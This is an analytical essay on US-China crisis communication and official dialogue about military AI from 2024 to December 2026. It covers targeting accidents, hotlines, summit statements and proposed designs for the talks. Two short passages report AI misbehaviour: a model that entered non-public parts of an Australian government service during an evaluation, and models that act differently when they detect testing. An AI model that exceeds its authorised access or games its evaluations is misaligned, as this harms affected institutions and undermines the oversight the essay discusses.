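Suppose an air defence battery with AI-assisted targeting shoots down a surveillance aircraft because its software mistook the plane for an attacker. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the main risks of such weapons, so a system that performed well on a test range could still fail over a crowded sea. A hotline can't help when the software makes the mistake, because nobody yet knows that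 anything is wrong. Better testing or a rule against using the system in untested conditions might have prevented the error.

Next, an officer has to approve the shot. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that AI advice can lead to mistaken targets and unintended escalation even when a human formally remains in control. Sun Chenghao of CISS similarly argued in his reply to Sisson that many systems with a human "in the loop" give that person little real chance to intervene. An officer who has ten seconds and no information except the machine's will probably accept its recommendation. The officer could stop the accident here, but only with time, independent evidence and permission to refuse.

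Once the plane is down, a call can help because the government that lost it needs to know whether the other side meant to attack. After an ordinary collision, commanders can question the pilot and study the radar tracks. With an AI system, they may not be able to reconstruct why it chose the target, so the caller may be able to say only that nobody ordered the attack, the battery is now off, and an investigation has begun. That is still worth saying, especially if the other side can see that the radar has stopped transmitting.

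Qi Haotian, writing in the 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues, designed a channel around this sort of partial knowledge. Officials would use it to establish whether an AI-related anomaly was real, local, faked or spreading, rather than to solve the crisis or assign blame. They would exchange a few facts, such as when the event occurred, what it affected, how confident they were about who caused it and what they had done to contain it. This seems more realistic than expecting a full explanation.

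The last step is the response, where the value of a call depends on whether people are still making the decisions. Jiang described a scenario in which one country's defensive AI reacts to suspicious network activity, and the other country mistakes the reaction for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened. If software carries out both the reaction and the retaliation, a call comes too late. Even with people in charge, the existing defence link would be too slow for a crisis that gives leaders only minutes, because its procedure does not require an immediate reply.

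Edelman himself gave a reason not to exaggerate the speed. The United States has mostly kept the ability to respond to cyberattacks when and how it chooses, despite predictions fifteen years earlier that they would force governments to make every decision "at network speed". He thought AI would put more pressure on decision-makers than cyber had, but the comparison suggests that governments can preserve time to think if they decide to. Sisson acknowledged that there is no accepted way to estimate how likely an AI-powered military crisis is.

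Testing and human control thus address the causes of the accident, while a crisis channel helps only between the damage and the response. That makes the Brookings roadmap's proposal on testing at least as important as a hotline, though compliance is harder to verify. Kahl explained that much military AI is software that could sit on civilian networks, and that an observer cannot easily tell whether a drone uses AI. Inspections close enough to find out could expose military secrets. He suggested that the two militaries exchange their testing principles and descriptions of their procedures, but not their code, and give notice of exercises with AI-enabled systems. Either side could still test carelessly in private, but it would have told the other what careful testing should involve.

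### Geneva, Lima and the absent PLA

The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council staff and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. The Chinese delegation came from the foreign ministry, the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office, and the agencies for science, industry, economic planning and the internet. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists no participants from the Pentagon or the PLA.

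Both governments called the talks constructive, but their accounts emphasized different concerns. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reports that the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. RSIS (2024) quotes the Chinese readout as taking a "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure". These were close to the two subjects that Webster and Hass had advised the governments to avoid. CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* reports that a US official had already told reporters that technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation", so the meeting could not act on the Chinese delegation's main complaint.

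Two years later, in the podcast recorded in Geneva, Hass called the Biden administration's attempt "shambolic". He said the diplomats had not prepared, and that the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the outcome. His lesson for the talks that Trump and Xi had since agreed to resume was to settle the agenda beforehand. Hass was outside government in 2024 and gave no details, but the public accounts support his claim that expectations differed. They are less clear about why. Better preparation could have kept export controls off the agenda only if Beijing had been willing to leave them out, and it may have regarded the meeting as a rare chance to object to them.

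The administration held no second round, but Biden and Xi achieved the early success that Webster and Hass had proposed when they met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl said at the Brookings webinar that the dialogue's members were proud to see the leaders endorse a principle the members had agreed on in their own discussions. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation pays for the dialogue, went further and credited the glossary for the leaders' progress. The experts had reported the same understanding seven months earlier, so they may have had some influence. The timing does not establish that they caused the agreement, which was easy for both governments to accept because neither had to give up a weapon or admit an inspector.

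The statement also leaves a good deal of room for AI, because it covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon but not the sensors and analysis that inform the decision. Gregory Allen, then at CSIS, had warned in 2022 that a Chinese AI-enabled warning system could wrongly report an American surprise attack, leading China to strike in what it believed was retaliation. This could happen even if a human made every decision. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, whose work AsiaOne cites, found signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear-related systems. Kahl wanted to add a pledge that neither side would use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command.

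Allen's larger objection was that the wrong Chinese officials were talking. A former director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, he disclosed in CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* that the Pentagon had twice asked to discuss AI risks with the PLA, which both times refused to put the subject on the agenda. Meanwhile, Chinese officials and state media were calling for international rules on military AI, as Zhou Bo, a PLA senior colonel, had done in the New York Times in 2020. Allen thought Beijing was winning praise for favouring dialogue while avoiding the burdens of taking part. He argued that the foreign ministry could not speak for the military with authority, because the ministry belongs to the government and the PLA to the Communist Party.

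The Lima statement is the best answer to Allen. Xi commands the PLA, so a principle he endorses carries weight with it that a foreign ministry position does not. On this one question, the United States got a commitment from Xi without going through the military. But an American officer cannot learn from a leader's statement how the PLA tests a targeting system, or whom to call when one fails.

On those matters the record up to mid-2026 mostly supports Allen. The Geneva delegation had no one from the PLA. The Track II talks have continued through three shifts in relations, and participants have discussed accidents and nuclear use in detail. But Schneider told the webinar that nobody in the dialogue could speak for either side's military. She added that the United States had published its policies on military AI, while the Americans were still waiting for comparable documents from China. The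 Chinese foreign ministry still handles AI as part of its arms control portfolio, the arrangement Allen considered inadequate.

Hass counsels patience in response. He said in the Geneva podcast that progress over seven years of meetings had been "jagged", with sudden advances after rounds that seemed to achieve nothing, and that he expected official talks to follow the same pattern. The dialogue's survival gives him some support, but its members want to talk, while Allen's complaint concerns an institution that twice declined to do so. Some of the Chinese participants are cautious too. Qi wants crisis lines for AI accidents, but Sun advised the two governments in 2026 to deepen the principles they already share instead of rushing into substantive military dialogue.

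## Military and AI channels under Trump, 2025 to December 2026

Trade dominated the first year of Trump's second term. The United States raised tariffs, China answered with export controls on rare earths, and by the spring of 2026 the two governments were preparing for Trump to visit Beijing under a truce. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American preparations.

On 1 April, with the United States at war with Iran and Trump's trip to meet Xi postponed to mid-May, Hass complained that only the economic channel was active in the preparations. In Brookings' *What does China want from a Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), a podcast discussion with three colleagues, he called the absence of a sustained strategic dialogue "a somewhat extraordinary event". Washington was moving Marines, a carrier group and parts of its missile defences from Asia to the Middle East, which he thought gave China the strategic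 space it most wanted. He had also heard that Chinese officials learned from the media that Trump meant to change the date of his trip. His complaint was only about the preparations, and the two militaries did hold their maritime consultations that May.

Shortly before the trip, Hass interviewed his colleague Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, for *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* Hass only asked questions, so the proposals are Chan's. Chan suggested common but non-binding safety guidelines for the most capable AI models, so that terrorists or criminals could not choose the less restricted country's model. He also wanted the governments to share limited information about attempted misuse, such as the prompts people had tried and their apparent aims. His third proposal was an AI emergency hotline for use during a crisis or an AI-enabled attack, to help the two sides work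 out who was responsible and perhaps coordinate a response.

Chan thought these steps were possible without much trust, because both countries are potential targets. He was less hopeful about military AI. He said neither side was likely to accept binding limits on its own forces, though Xi might want official talks on military uses to reduce the risk of miscalculation.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May and agreed to resume official talks on AI, which the two governments had held only once, in Geneva in 2024. Defence chiefs Pete Hegseth and Dong Jun were in the delegations, according to China-US Focus. CSIS's *A Summit of Equals* judged that discussions on AI safety protocols seemed to have begun but had produced no agreement.

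In Brookings' *What Beijing got from the Trump-Xi summit* (2026), Hass was struck that the two governments issued separate, uncoordinated statements about the meeting. He recalled that they had once negotiated joint statements painstakingly, and had later moved to separate but coordinated fact sheets. This matters for crisis channels because governments that haven't agreed in writing what a channel is for can later disagree about whether to use it for a particular incident. In the same discussion, Chan wanted to know who would take part in the AI talks, whether they would include technical experts, and whether the talks could serve as a channel during a crisis.

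In the podcast that Brookings recorded in Geneva and released on 1 July, Hass advised that diplomats settle the agenda and expected results before the two sides met. Edelman said on the programme that Hass had "functionally" run Xi's previous state visit to the United States. Trump and Xi had announced the AI talks knowing that they would meet again in September, and Hass took this as a sign that they expected some progress by then. He suggested discussing AI's capacity to amplify cyberattacks and threaten critical infrastructure, where both countries felt vulnerable. Edelman added biological weapons, but doubted that the leaders could discuss something so sensitive. Hass expected progress to be uneven, as it had been in the unofficial talks.

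### The September agreements

American and Chinese officials held a first session on AI in September, during the eighth round of their trade consultations. China's Commerce Ministry announced the session, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments were now discussing AI through the economic channel, which Hass thought they relied on too heavily, and they still had not set up the strategic dialogue he wanted.

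Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The two governments published their accounts on 26 September. Both said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). An AI dialogue was planned for November.

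The two governments had agreed that their militaries would sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to the Chinese release reported in Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). The release gave no terms, so it is unclear whether the memorandum would shorten the 24 hours that either side has to answer a request for a call, or require an answer at all.

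The two governments' accounts were closer than in May, since both reported the same main items, but they used different names for the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had chosen that term over "artificial intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reports. The Chinese foreign ministry called it the China-US AI Dialogue. This was an improvement by the standard of Hass's complaint in May, but the two governments had not yet issued a shared text.

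Some critics thought the leaders had put off the difficult part. Prescott (2026) warned in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, that people might remember the summit as a "fatal blunder" in which Washington, Beijing and the AI industry chose ceremony over action. According to the episode notes to Sun and Parcover's *Xi's Visit to Washington* (2026), the two leaders prolonged their trade truce by two months but otherwise achieved little. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead in AI.

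Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a research organisation in Beijing, was more favourable. He told Wu that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability less dependent on the two leaders. The critics had the stronger case in September, because every item on military or AI risk was a promise of a later step. Officials' next actions would determine whether the summit had postponed the hard questions or begun to deal with them.

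### November and the position in early December

The militaries met first, on 2 and 3 November, when their crisis communications working group held its annual session in Washington. The Pentagon sent its principal director for China, and the PLA sent a senior colonel from its office for international military cooperation. According to the Pentagon's account, carried in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), they discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. The account does not mention AI or the memorandum.

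On 15 November the South China Morning Post reported that negotiators were trying to agree on the memorandum before the next summit, but that disputes inside the Trump administration were slowing them down. *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Tserkovny, 2026) relayed the report in the Russian magazine Profil. Beijing was the reluctant side in most earlier disputes over crisis channels. If the report is right, Hass also has to persuade officials in Washington that the channels are needed.

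In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent described the AI side of the agreement. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as wanting the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He said they had also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

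A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. Chan had asked largely the same questions in May. China's summary did not list the subjects that Bessent expected to discuss. The EconoTimes article also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical failure as an attack.

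Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers far more than the principle Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in 2024, which was only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it is weaker, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it.

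Bessent's statement is also one side's account. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This principle applies to AI in general, and the passage does not mention the armed forces. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a constructive relationship of strategic stability, and the plan could make the military and AI channels part of a wider programme.

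It is not clear whether officials held a separate AI session in November, or whether the militaries signed the memorandum after the middle of that month. By November 17 the governments had announced no date for an AI session, and Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting itself would advance the dialogue. In early December the two countries had agreed on an AI incident channel but had not explained publicly how it would work. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida, which gave officials another deadline of the kind Hass had described in July.

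The dispute over chips could still interrupt these channels. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported a warm meeting that left disagreements over AI chips and export controls unresolved. A day later, analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the détente. Beijing suspended military talks in 2022 because of tensions over Taiwan, and the AI dialogue, which began inside the trade consultations, may be just as vulnerable to a trade dispute.

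### Military accidents and the AI channel

Bessent's channel suits incidents like one OpenAI disclosed in 2026. During an internal training and evaluation exercise in June, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records were involved. If an American model got into a Chinese government network in the same way, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that the intrusion was an accident before Beijing treated it as espionage.

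Chan wanted a hotline that covered more than the one Bessent described, on which a government would report a failure of its own country's models. The two governments could also use Chan's hotline during an attack by an unknown group, when neither might know whose model the attackers had used.

Neither version is obviously suited to reporting an accident with a weapon. In Edelman's example, an anti-aircraft system that uses some AI malfunctions. Its targeting software might be a small program trained on radar data, with little in common with the models that companies test before release. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the phrase does not show whether such a system would be covered. But Bessent spoke of incidents involving models, and his other examples concerned the release of advanced models.

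Even if the software counted, the people who knew what had happened would be in the armed forces, and neither government has said whether its military would have access to the AI channel. An alert about a misfired missile might have to go from a field commander to a civilian ministry, then to a civilian ministry in the other country, and then to that country's commanders. The defence telephone link is slow, but it connects the two militaries.

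Some dangers would not produce an alert. Officers who believe a false warning do not know that there is an incident to report. A military that uses an advanced model to break into the other side's networks would not want to announce it. It could even use the channel to pass off the intrusion as a malfunction, which the other government would find hard to check. LaRoche worried that one side might mistake a failure for an attack, but the opposite mistake is also possible.

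This makes the unsigned memorandum more important for military AI than the AI channel. After an AI-related shooting, one government could at least use a faster military line to tell the other that nobody had ordered it. Engineers could join the discussion later if the two governments had decided beforehand how to include them.

In the May podcast, Jonathan Czin, another of Hass's colleagues, warned Americans not to rely on a personal relationship with Xi. He recalled that Xi had purged Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior officer, earlier in the year, although the two had known each other all their lives. The purge may also affect crisis calls, because the fall of a man so close to Xi gives Chinese officers another reason not to speak without political approval.

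### Rival designs for the dialogue

Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, favours negotiated limits, the most demanding design. Unlike a call, which comes after an accident, a limit can prevent one. For example, a ban on fielding autonomous weapons without agreed tests would apply before anyone fired. But verifying compliance would be as hard as it is for testing.

James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said "The short answer is no" when asked at a Brookings event on 6 October whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he thought the two countries saw the risks too differently and lacked the data such negotiations need. He preferred standards, principles and guidelines. A few years of exchanging information could weaken his objection,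 which is more about current conditions than about arms control in principle.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose a technical exchange, which would require less of both governments. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment made a similar case at the October event, arguing that specialists could improve safety practices without binding either country, for instance by comparing ways to test models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Chan suggested "selective sharing", starting with limited or already public information about incidents and adding to it over time. Bessent's agenda for the November talks resembled this kind of exchange. Such an exchange could make advanced models safer in both countries, but the specialists who test commercial models cannot speak for the officers who deploy weapons.

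The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposes a standing dialogue modelled on the 1998 maritime agreement. It suits military AI better than the other designs because officers would lead the delegations and could send specific problems to working groups. But it would share the weaknesses of the maritime agreement, which Beijing could suspend and which never provided a line for use during a crisis. The dialogue would still need the memorandum as well.

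Other countries might prefer an international body. At the UN conference in Geneva, Edelman heard calls for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. He doubted that international organisations could keep up with AI when national governments were already falling behind, and he noted that private companies, not states, had developed most of it. He expected talks between Washington and Beijing to stay at the forefront because they have the most to gain from AI and the most to lose if it goes wrong.

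Hass's July advice concerns preparation more than institutions, so it fits several of these designs. The 1998 model would build in the agreed agenda he demands, since neither side could add a subject alone. The topics he chose, cyber threats and infrastructure, suit a technical exchange. He did not ask for negotiated limits in July, although in 2022 he, Kim and Bader had wanted limits on the military use of new technologies.

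His starting point, hackers and terrorists, is a sensible way to get talks going because it is an easier subject than missiles. Neither government has to admit that its own forces might fail. Sheehan had similarly modest hopes for the first November meeting, wanting a regular dialogue and some means of communicating about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Chan thought both feasible. But civilian officials could achieve both without the PLA ever discussing how it tests an AI-enabled weapon, and addressing the accidents that Hass and Edelman fear most would still depend on the military channel.
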